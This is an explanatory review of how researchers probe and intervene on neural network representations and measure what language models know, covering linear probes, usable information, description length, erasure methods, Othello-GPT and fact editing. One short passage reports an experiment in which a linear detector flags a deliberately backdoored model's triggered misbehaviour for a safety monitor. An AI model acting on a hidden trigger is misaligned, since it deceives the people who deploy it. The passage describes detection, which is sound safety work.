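Suppose a layer with two activations represents three concepts, A, B and C, as arrows 120 degrees apart. Each input contains two of the concepts in varying strengths, and its representation is the sum of their arrows. In the training data, A and C never occur together. A linear probe can then detect A perfectly by measuring how far the representation leans towards A and away from C, which amounts to subtracting C's strength from A's. If an input contains both A and C, this probe wrongly classifies A as absent whenever C is stronger. No linear probe can detect A correctly for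 all three pairs. Yet the representation still identifies the pair, because the sum always lies between the arrows of the two concepts present.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, studied this failure in synthetic data with up to 10,000 concepts. They compared linear probes with sparse coding, which searches for a small set of directions that adds up to a given representation. When sparse coding was given the true directions, a classifier using its results was about 97% accurate on new combinations of concepts, for every number of concepts tested. When sparse coding had to learn the directions from data, the classifier reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, versus 83% for a linear probe on the activations. With many more concepts, sparse coding learned the directions badly, and the classifier was less accurate than the probe.

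They also estimate that if 100 out of a million concepts are active at once, a layer needs about 920 activations for a nonlinear method to recover them and about 20,000 for a linear one. A typical language model has 4,096 per layer. Both estimates come from formulas that leave out an unknown constant factor, so they illustrate the size of the gap but don't show that 4,096 activations are too few for linear probes.

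No one has tested whether probes on real language models fail in this way. On eight ordinary text-classification datasets, linear probes on Gemma-2-2B averaged 95.6% and sparse coding averaged 95.8%. But the test texts did not systematically combine concepts in new ways, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public natural-language benchmark that does.

### What a good result supports

Suppose a linear probe trained on one layer's activations predicts parts of speech more accurately than the same probe trained on an untrained network's activations or on the words alone. Suppose it also beats the same probe trained to predict random tags, and stays accurate on new kinds of text. The researcher can then claim that training has made parts of speech linearly decodable from that layer, at the measured accuracy, for text similar to the test text.

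An accurate probe can be all a user needs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes an experiment on language models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared. A simple linear detector recognised the triggered cases with an AUC above 0.99. A safety monitor can use such a detector to raise an alarm even if no one knows how the model produces the behaviour.

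A probe's success at decoding parts of speech from a layer doesn't show how the layer is organised, because parts of speech might account for only a tiny share of the variance in its activations. If probes on other layers fail, those layers may still contain the information. The probe's success also doesn't show that the information affects the model's output, because later layers may not use it.

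## How can the result of a probe be stated in bits?

Researchers can state a probe's result in bits by comparing the average code length of the labels with and without the representation. A correct label takes 0.97 bits to encode if the probe gave it a probability of 0.51 but only 0.01 bits if the probability was 0.99, although both count the same toward accuracy. Researchers disagree about what the difference in average code length measures, and according to one argument from 2020, a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the network.

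### Why a perfect probe would reveal nothing

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reason about three variables in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*: T, a property such as a word's part of speech; S, the sentence; and R, the representation a network computes for the word.

1. A probe should measure how much R reveals about T, which is the mutual information I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R).
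2. The network computes R from S, so by the data-processing inequality R can't contain more information about T than S does.
3. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same numbers, so an observer with unlimited computing power could recover S from R. R therefore can't contain less information about T either.
4. Nobody can calculate H(T|R) directly, but a probe's average code length equals H(T|R) plus an error that is never negative. Subtracting the code length from H(T) gives a lower limit on the mutual information, and the best-performing probe gives the closest limit.

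It follows that researchers should use the most powerful probe they can train, and that a perfect probe would give the same result for BERT's representations as for the sentence itself. Such a probe would measure a fact about language, not about BERT. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes grammar or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because mutual information doesn't distinguish the two.

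They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of its sentence. In English, parts of speech have an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best probe reduced this to 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, so BERT had a gain of 0.16 bits over fastText. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, a gain of −0.13 bits. The gain was negative in six of the eleven languages.

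In theory, BERT's gain in information over fastText can't be negative, since anyone who has BERT's representation of a word can identify the word and look up its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues explain that a probe can't learn this look-up from limited data. A probe may therefore fail to extract information that the representation contains. They end by asking researchers to define "ease of extraction" more rigorously.

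### Where the replies disagree

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accept the mathematics but reject the idea that probes should measure mutual information. A representation that assigned every sentence its own arbitrary number would have the same mutual information with grammar as BERT's representation, but it would be far less useful. They argue that a probe should measure how much more accessible the network has made grammar.

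*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) drops the assumption that the observer knows the true probabilities. Its Bayesian mutual information measures the information available to an observer with limited background knowledge and data. For such an observer, more data can add information, processing a representation can make it more informative, and some information can make predictions worse.

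Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, still aim to measure mutual information but defend Hewitt and Liang's dichotomy. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes their analysis, a probe's code length combines the entropy of the labels, the mutual information and the probe's own error. A long code could therefore mean that the representation contains little information or that the probe extracts it badly. Zhu and Rudzicz recommend choosing probes by comparing them with a randomised control, not by code length alone.

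*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) accepts the whole argument and still prefers the probe with the highest estimate of mutual information, but uses it to find out whether the information is concentrated in a few activations or spread over many.

### Usable information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) consider an observer who can use only certain models, instead of one with unlimited computing power. They call this set of models, which could be all linear probes, a predictive family, V. Each model f takes an input, or no input (written ∅), and returns a probability for each label. The family must also let the observer ignore the input. For any prediction that one of its models can produce, the family must include a model that gives that same prediction for every input and for ∅. A linear probe does this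 when its weights are zero, because its output then depends only on its constants.

The V-entropy is the lowest average code length that the family can achieve or approach:

H_V(Y) = min E[−log2 f[∅](Y)] without the input, and

H_V(Y|X) = min E[−log2 f[X](Y)] with it.

The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

V-information, which measures how much X helps a family of models V predict Y, is never negative, and it is zero if X and Y are independent. If V contains every possible function, it equals mutual information. With a smaller family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted text that anyone could decrypt with enough computing power. The encrypted text has as much mutual information with its topic as the original does. But a family of ordinary language models can extract almost no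 information about the topic from it, so decrypting the text creates usable information.

The same effect appears in the earlier case of a probe that has to tell whether two activations, a and b, differ. If the four combinations of 0 and 1 are equally likely, the label has 1 bit of entropy and 1 bit of mutual information with the activations.

A linear probe can get three of the four cases right, but doing so doesn't save any bits. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of 3/4 for (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0). Changing either activation from 0 to 1 then raises the odds of "different" from 1:3 to 3:1, a factor of 9. Because the probe is linear, changing both raises the odds by a factor of 81, to 27:1. The right answer for (1,1) is "same", which gets a probability of only 1/28. The average code length is (3 × 0.415 + 4.81)/4 = 1.51 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing. The best linear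 probe ignores the activations and gives both answers a probability of 1/2, so the usable information is 0 bits.

If the next layer computes h = |a − b|, which takes two ReLU units, increasing the weight of a linear probe on h can bring its code length arbitrarily close to zero. The usable information is now 1 bit, while the mutual information with the label is 1 bit in both layers.

R², the measure that Kutluozen and colleagues used, is closely related to usable information. If the family predicts a number with a linear function and a normal distribution of a certain fixed width, the usable information, calculated with natural logarithms, equals R² times the variance of the number.

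### Single examples and partial inputs

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extended the measure to single examples. They train one model, g′, on inputs and labels, and another, g, on the labels alone. For an input x with label y, the pointwise V-information is

PVI(x→y) = log2 g′[x](y) − log2 g[∅](y).

Its average over all examples is the usable information. They used whole language models as the family to measure how difficult a dataset is for a given model, but the formula applies equally to a probe on a representation.

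A single example can have a negative value. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, BERT's value for "Wash you!" was −4.6 bits, meaning that the model given the sentence assigned the label "ungrammatical" about 1/25 of the probability assigned by the model without the sentence. Some of the sentences with the lowest values were mislabeled.

Measuring in bits can also expose a problem before accuracy does. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. After ten passes through the data, usable information was at its lowest for every model, although accuracy on new pairs had fallen only slightly. The probability that the models gave to the correct labels had dropped well before they began to choose wrong ones.

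Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, use the measure to find which part of an input carries the information. The language model T5 can extract 0.969 bits of information about the labels from SNLI's sentence pairs. When the researchers gave T5 only the words that the two sentences shared, 0.289 bits remained. In a dataset of hate speech, a list of offensive words accounted for 0.563 of the 0.649 bits that DistilGPT2 could use.

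### What a layer adds to a baseline

Researchers often train one probe on a layer and another on the network's original word vectors, then compare the results. This comparison can understate what the layer contains. Suppose a layer keeps only the part-of-speech information that a word's identity doesn't settle, such as whether "run" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on this layer does worse than one on the word vectors, even though the layer contains information they lack.

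Conditional probing gives the word vectors, B, to both probes. One probe receives B with zeros in place of the layer's representation, and the other receives B together with the representation R. The difference between their code lengths estimates

I_V(R→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R).

The second probe can ignore R, so the true value can't be negative. Pimentel and colleagues had trained their probes separately, so BERT could appear to contain less information than fastText.

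Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo with linear probes. With separate probes, the first layer had 0.20 more bits of information about parts of speech than the word vectors, and the second had 0.16 more. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. About half of the apparent decline between the layers was therefore a loss of information that the word vectors already provided. In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, information about parts of speech also lasted into deeper layers than separate probes had indicated. Conditioning made no difference to the results for sentiment.

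*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds an upper reference point. Its floor is the score possible from information the researcher chooses to suit the question, and its ceiling is the score possible from the full input. A score of 0.6 is impressive between a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.65, but not between 0.58 and 0.95.

### Counting the effort of learning

Usable information depends only on the best probe in the family, regardless of how many examples it takes to find it. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov also account for the number of examples needed. They measure the total bits needed to send all the labels to someone who has the representations but no trained probe.

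A property that takes many examples to learn has a long online code, because this code predicts each block of labels using a probe trained on the earlier blocks. The variational code includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, so it is long if the property requires a complicated probe.

Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which every word has a random tag. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The table shows the length of the online code for 950,028 tags.

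| Representation | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate with random tags than with real ones. But it had to memorise each word's random tag separately, and the code for the random tags was 75% longer.

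The variational code showed the same pattern, and its training method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. On layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers shrank to 55 and 35 units for the real tags and to 272 and 260 for the random ones. Blier and Ollivier had found the variational code much worse than the online code on images, but here the two codes gave similar lengths. Voita and Titov suspect that the earlier result was due to the variational method used there.

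Code length was also more stable than accuracy. In eight of the ten probe settings tried on the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. When only the random seed changed, layer 1 sometimes had higher accuracy than layer 2 and sometimes lower, while the two layers' code lengths stayed clearly different.

The method also separates trained networks from untrained ones better than accuracy does. In another experiment on parts of speech, a probe got 97.8% right on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a version with random layers, but the random version's online code was 53% longer. But when the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code for the second layer was slightly longer with the trained network than with the random one (56.8 versus 54.3 kilobits).

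### Does the result depend too much on the observer?

All these figures depend on the researcher's choice of probe, and two families of probes can rank the same representations in opposite order. For example, a single activation that matches the label 90% of the time contains 0.53 bits of usable information, both for linear probes and for probes with a hidden layer. The pair of activations a and b from the earlier example contains 0 bits for linear probes but 1 bit for probes with a hidden layer.

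Hewitt and colleagues point out that description length also requires choosing a family of probes, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the online code depends on the learning algorithm. Voita and Titov's ten settings were all networks with one or two hidden layers, so their results show stability only among similar probes.

The number of examples affects the two measures differently. Usable information is defined for the whole distribution of data, so more examples only make the estimate more precise. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimate's error. The bound typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n examples and is larger for more complex families.

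Description length changes with the size of the dataset, even if the estimate is exact. Suppose each label has an entropy of 1 bit, learning the property takes 5,000 bits, and each label then takes 0.2 bits to send with the trained probe. Sending 10,000 labels takes 7,000 bits, so the code is 1.4 times shorter than one without a probe. With the same representation and probe, sending 100,000 labels takes 25,000 bits, so the code is 4 times shorter.

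*Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) compares languages with datasets of different sizes by dividing the length of a uniform code, which gives every label the same probability, by the measured length. This ratio corrects for the number of labels but still favours larger datasets, because the bits needed to learn the task are spread over more labels. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) defines compression as the inverse ratio, so a low value there corresponds to a high value in the subphoneme study.

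The reply to the objection is that usable information can only be measured relative to a particular user. Encrypted text, for example, is informative only to a reader who has the key. Hewitt and colleagues therefore treat the family of probes as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. Choosing a linear family means hypothesizing that a weighted sum of activations is enough to read the property.

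*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) gives a practical example in which the usable information in a text depends on the observer. Frey and Ethayarajh had GPT-5-mini act as an AI agent making decisions about products on Etsy, an online marketplace, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict those decisions from the product listings. Listings written after ChatGPT's release contained 0.143 bits more usable information about the decisions than earlier ones, over 40% of the largest possible increase. A study with human readers found little or no change in the information that people could use, a difference that a single figure for the information in the text would not show.

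The reply works for questions that specify an observer, but "How much does this network know?" doesn't specify one. The most natural choice would be the network itself. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical account, requires that the network be able to exploit the information, but a separately trained probe shows only what the probe can exploit. How closely observers agree may also depend on the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the pointwise values from different language models correlated above 0.80 on SNLI but only at 0.40 to 0.65 on the grammar dataset.

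Estimates also depend on how well training works. Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge that training a large model is not guaranteed to find the best member of its family, so a low figure may reflect poor training. Some applications avoid training. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) looks for the layer of a language model that has the most usable information about the answer to a question. It uses the KL divergence between the layer's predictions with and without a supporting passage as a substitute for usable information, and acknowledges that this substitute has no definitive guarantee.

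*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) uses bits differently, to test whether a probe could have learned its task without information from the network. For example, if a probe's weights can hold at most 10,000 bits and there are a million random yes-or-no training labels, the weights can store only 0.01 bits per label, so the probe's accuracy on those labels can't exceed about 56%. The paper concludes that a small probe with high accuracy on a large dataset must be using information in the network.

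That conclusion is too strong for most properties of interest, because their labels aren't random. A probe may need few bits to learn a simple rule and can apply it to a million examples. The probes on ELMo's random layers did well because those layers preserved enough of the words and their context for the probes to learn such rules themselves.

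## Does the network use what a probe finds?

Researchers can't tell from a probe's accuracy or its result in bits whether the network's later layers use the information the probe finds about a property. To find out, they have to change either the training task, so that the property becomes useless, or the representation, so that the property disappears or takes a different value.

### Properties that a task doesn't need

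In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) changed the task. They trained networks on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three possible answers as SNLI. In one version, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs.

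A probe then classified the main verb of each new sentence as past or present tense. On one network it was right 82.8% of the time after the past-tense training and 82.9% after the ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar.

Much of this information came from word vectors trained earlier on other text. When the same network started with random word vectors, the probe got only 63–64% right. But the results were again almost equal for the two versions of the task, so the network encoded even the remaining information whether or not it could help with the task.

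Networks can also retain pure noise. In an artificial task, a network had to determine whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could identify which strings contained it far more often than chance. Shrinking the representation lowered the probe's accuracy without harming the network's performance on its own task, which suggests that a network with spare capacity retains details it doesn't use.

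### Erasing a property

If a network uses a property, erasing it from the representation should make the network's output worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this test to BERT:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's last representation of each word.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier relies on.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, remove its directions too, and repeat until no classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
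4. Pass the result to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

For example, suppose a classifier computes the score 3a + 4b from two activations, a and b. The representation (5, 0) has a score of 15. Removing the part that lies along the classifier's direction leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has a score of 0. Every other representation also ends up with a score of 0, so the classifier can no longer tell them apart.

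Removing almost anything from a representation does some damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions and compared the results. Before anything was removed, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly, because its input included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Words right, property erased | Words right, random directions erased |
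|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 11.4% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 13.2% | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 31.8% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect the starts and ends of phrases well, but erasing this information did not harm BERT's performance, so the model's final step evidently doesn't depend on it. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer may already have used it.

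They also report almost no rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure (0.085, where 1 is a perfect match). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because raw accuracy doesn't account for how well a probe could do by always guessing the most common label. That guess scores 86% for named entities, so the probe's 93.5% is a poor result, while 76% is a good one for grammatical relations. If accuracy is measured as the gain over this guess, the same table gives a rank correlation of 0.77. Six properties are too few to establish either figure, and the phrase boundaries are better evidence against inferring use from accuracy.

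### Erasing less

Erasing grammatical relations meant removing 738 directions from a BERT representation that has only 768 activations, which may destroy much besides grammar. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties and added two methods that remove only about one direction per class.

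Mean projection removes the directions in which the average representation of one class differs from the average of the others. LEACE removes the same differences while changing the representations as little as possible. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average representation. A linear classifier's average scores over a class's examples equal its scores for the class's average representation. If all classes have the same average representation, they therefore get the same average scores, and variation around those scores cannot lower the classifier's expected loss.

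The method replaces each representation x with

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the overall average. W rescales the representations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that correlates with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. What the formula subtracts is therefore just the part that a linear classifier could have used.

The next table gives BERT's accuracy after each kind of erasure, with the result for equally many random directions in brackets.

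| Property | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

In this rerun, the original method did less damage than random erasure for two of the three properties, so by its own standard it gave no evidence that BERT uses them. It could hardly have met that standard for grammatical relations, because it removed 779 directions, and removing 779 random directions from 768 activations leaves nothing.

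Both newer methods passed for all three properties. BERT's last step uses grammar, but much less than the original experiment suggested, since BERT still gets 87% of words right without linear information about grammatical relations. When LEACE erased information about the 12 parts of speech, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 88% to 21% in a small sample, while accuracy on verbs didn't change.

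LEACE does not guarantee that erased information is hidden from nonlinear predictors. In the earlier example of two activations that are each 0 or 1, the pairs that differ and the pairs that match have the same average, (0.5, 0.5). LEACE would therefore leave them unchanged, and a probe with a hidden layer could still tell them apart. For this reason, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also tests erased representations with nonlinear predictors.

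### A network that learned a board game

Researchers can also change a property's value and check whether the output changes to match. The best-known case concerns Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs already on the board.

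Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, received each game only as a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, and learned to predict the next square. Its training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board.

After training, the network's most probable move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorising games alone does not explain this, because a second network, trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, made illegal moves 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

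Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got 20.4% of squares wrong at their best layer, not much better than 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at their best layer, compared with at least 25.4% on the untrained network.

To test whether the network used this information, they picked a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe classified the disc as black. They repeated this in each later layer and let the network predict a move. If the altered board had ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted every illegal move among them and every legal move missing. Measured against the altered board, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 such errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

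Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the problem was the labels, which recorded each disc as black or white. The network instead represents discs as "mine" or "yours" from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is. Because the players take turns, a "mine" disc is black on odd moves and white on even ones. To work out the colour, a probe has to compare whether the disc is "mine" with whether the move is odd. No linear probe can do that, just as none can judge whether two activations differ.

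With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, a higher accuracy than the nonlinear probes had reached with colours. The edits also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations in each layer, and removed a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with it |
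|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour in small steps | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards that no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour by adding a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy at matching the models' representations to the board without labelled examples, which makes it unlikely that the board representation is a quirk of one network. But this accuracy, too, measures only what can be decoded, so the evidence that a network uses the board representation still comes from the edits.

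### Where are facts in the weights?

Changing activations affects the network's response to one input. To change what the network has stored, researchers have to edit its weights, so they would like to know which weights hold a given fact.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave a language model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. They added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less probable. They then ran the noisy prompt many times, each time restoring the original activations at one position and layer, and measured how much of the lost probability returned. Restoring the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had a strong effect, and the feed-forward parts accounted for much of it.

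"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" inferred that some of GPT's feed-forward layers supply facts about the subject of a prompt. Its editing method, ROME, treats a feed-forward weight matrix as a table that maps a representation of the subject to information about it, and makes a small change to one entry. After an edit that changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model also completed differently worded prompts about the tower as though it were in Rome.

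In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) edited facts at many different layers to check whether the success of the earlier edits confirmed the tracing, as it had seemed to. The strength of the tracing result at a layer barely predicted how well an edit there would work. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did.

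Tracing shows which activations can restore an answer after noise has disrupted it, whereas an edit only has to insert a new answer at some layer, which can override whatever earlier layers supplied. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited weights held the original fact. The fact also need not be stored in a single place. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, a fact and its reverse took up as much capacity as two unrelated facts, so an edit to one might leave the other in place.

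Developers can edit a network without settling this dispute, by testing many layers and keeping the one that works best. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still include editing based on localisation among the safety applications of interpretability.

### What can go wrong with an intervention

An intervention can put a network into a state that no real input would produce, and how it responds may reveal little about how it normally works. The random noise in causal tracing carries this risk. Li and colleagues addressed the risk by editing Othello-GPT's activations to represent boards that no legal game can reach. The network's predictions still matched those boards, with only 0.06 errors on average. This suggests that the network works out legal moves from the individual squares and doesn't depend on having been trained on similar positions.

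The network may also have a second way to reach the same answer. In the second half of a game, Othello-GPT often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it uses simpler rules when few empty squares are left. But editing the network's internal representation of the board late in the game still changed its moves, leaving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network may combine both methods, or make a quick first estimate and refine it. Erasing one source of information in such a network might do no damage, even if the network normally uses it.

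Later layers can also undo an edit. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a disc's colour at one layer, and the next layer changed it back. They had to repeat the edit in the following layers before the new colour lasted. Nanda and colleagues likewise had to edit several layers to change the network's predictions. They suggest that later layers may still use information from before the edit, or that the network may repair its own calculations.

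Side effects are hardest to avoid when properties occur together. A word's position in a sentence correlates with its grammatical role, so erasing the role may also erase some information about position. To check for such losses, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to BERT after the erasure and retrained its last step. Accuracy returned to 97% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing the relations had removed more than intended. The check can miss some side effects, since retraining can make up for other losses too. With LEACE, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recovered about 97% accuracy for all three properties they tested.

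### When does a state represent something?

Philosophers have long asked what makes an internal state a representation of something, rather than a state that only correlates with it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned this question into three criteria for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. The third criterion is needed because a representation should help to explain failures as well as successes, as an error on a map can explain why someone took a wrong turn.

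Othello-GPT clearly meets the first criterion, since probes read the board far better from the trained network than from an untrained one. The edits are strong evidence that it meets the second, and they also show that the third can be met. After an edit, the activations indicate a black disc on a square that holds a white one, and this error leads the network to choose moves that would be legal only if the disc were black.

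In that case, however, the researchers created the error, and natural errors are harder to interpret. Late in a game the probes misread more squares, but the network can still predict legal moves, so those misreadings don't explain any failure. The network may no longer need an exact board, or the probe may be inaccurate. A better test would use a network that Li and colleagues trained on championship games, whose most probable move is illegal 5% of the time. If those illegal moves were legal on the board that a probe reads from the activations, the network would be misrepresenting the board without anyone's intervention.

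Whether a network misrepresents something also depends on which formats count as usable. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a view on which only linearly decodable information is usable, so the mistakes of the best possible linear decoder may count as misrepresentations. This view would imply that Othello-GPT misrepresents about a fifth of the squares when discs are labelled black or white, but only 0.4% when the same network is tested with the labels "mine" and "yours".

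*Representation in large language models* accepts criteria close to Harding's first two but leaves out the third, misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain success or failure by themselves. It also objects to defining representation relative to a task, at least in a general theory. This objection matters little for Othello-GPT, whose only task is predicting legal moves. But a chatbot has many tasks, and the same activations could meet Harding's use criterion when it translates a sentence but not when it judges whether the sentence is true.

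## What do a model's answers show about what it knows?

Probes and interventions require access to a network's weights or activations, which outsiders don't have for most leading chatbots. But anyone can ask a chatbot questions, and counting the correct answers is the most common way to measure what it knows. The count is hard to interpret because a model can fail to produce a fact stored in its weights, or answer correctly without having stored the fact.

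### From blanks to questions

In 2019, Fabio Petroni and colleagues introduced LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank tests. They turned facts from databases into sentences such as "The capital of Germany is ___" and checked whether a language model ranked the right word first. Li credits them with first showing that language models can serve as stores of facts. A year later, Adam Roberts and colleagues asked models whole questions with no text to consult, a format called closed-book question answering, and found that larger models answered more of them correctly.

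The score also depended on the wording. Zhengbao Jiang and colleagues found in 2020 that other wordings could get more facts out of the same model, so a score from a single wording is a lower limit on what the model can supply. Trying many wordings can overstate what the model knows, because each one is another chance to guess correctly. A model that picks at random from ten countries is right 10% of the time, but over five independent attempts it has a 41% chance of being right at least once.

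The early question sets eventually became too easy for models. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions chosen to be so hard that the best models of the time got fewer than half right. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has a set of questions about things many users want to know, with answers in Wikipedia, but this set too includes only questions that are difficult for models. A score of 50% on such a test therefore doesn't mean that a model knows half of all facts, or half of what people ask about.

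### What a wrong answer may mean

A model may answer wrongly because its weights don't contain the fact, or because they contain it but the model fails to produce it, as happened in Allen-Zhu and Li's network trained on one biography per person.

A model may also decline to answer, which Li warns can lower its score by tens of percentage points. Or the model may misread the question. When Calderon and colleagues asked which existing highway became most of US 1, a small model replied that US 1 "was primarily assigned to transport goods".

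Finally, the answer key may be at fault. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. Many of the original questions were near-duplicates, including 119 about the founding of Colombian municipalities. They later checked the remaining 1,218 questions against several sources and discarded 145 (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. They also gave numerical answers a margin of error. For example, the key for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 was 8,282. The original grader marked 8,333 wrong, but the new one accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

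These corrections raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0% to 58.4%, although the model hadn't changed. Haas and colleagues then removed 73 questions that three other leading models had all answered correctly, and the score fell to 55.6%.

### What a right answer may mean

A model can sometimes work out an answer it hasn't stored. One question in SimpleQA Verified is about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, and a model that knows both birth years can subtract them. Haas and colleagues classify 3.7% of the questions in this benchmark as requiring reasoning and 7.3% as requiring several steps.

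The model may also have seen the test itself, because published questions can end up in training data. *SimpleQA Verified*, a page where the research institute Epoch AI describes how it runs the benchmark, reports a suspicion that this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct.

Or the model may have guessed. Suppose it gets 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions right, each with four options, and picks at random whenever it doesn't know. It then gets three-quarters of its guesses wrong, so 30 wrong answers imply 40 guesses. Ten of those were lucky, and the model knew 60 answers. In general,

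share known = (s − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

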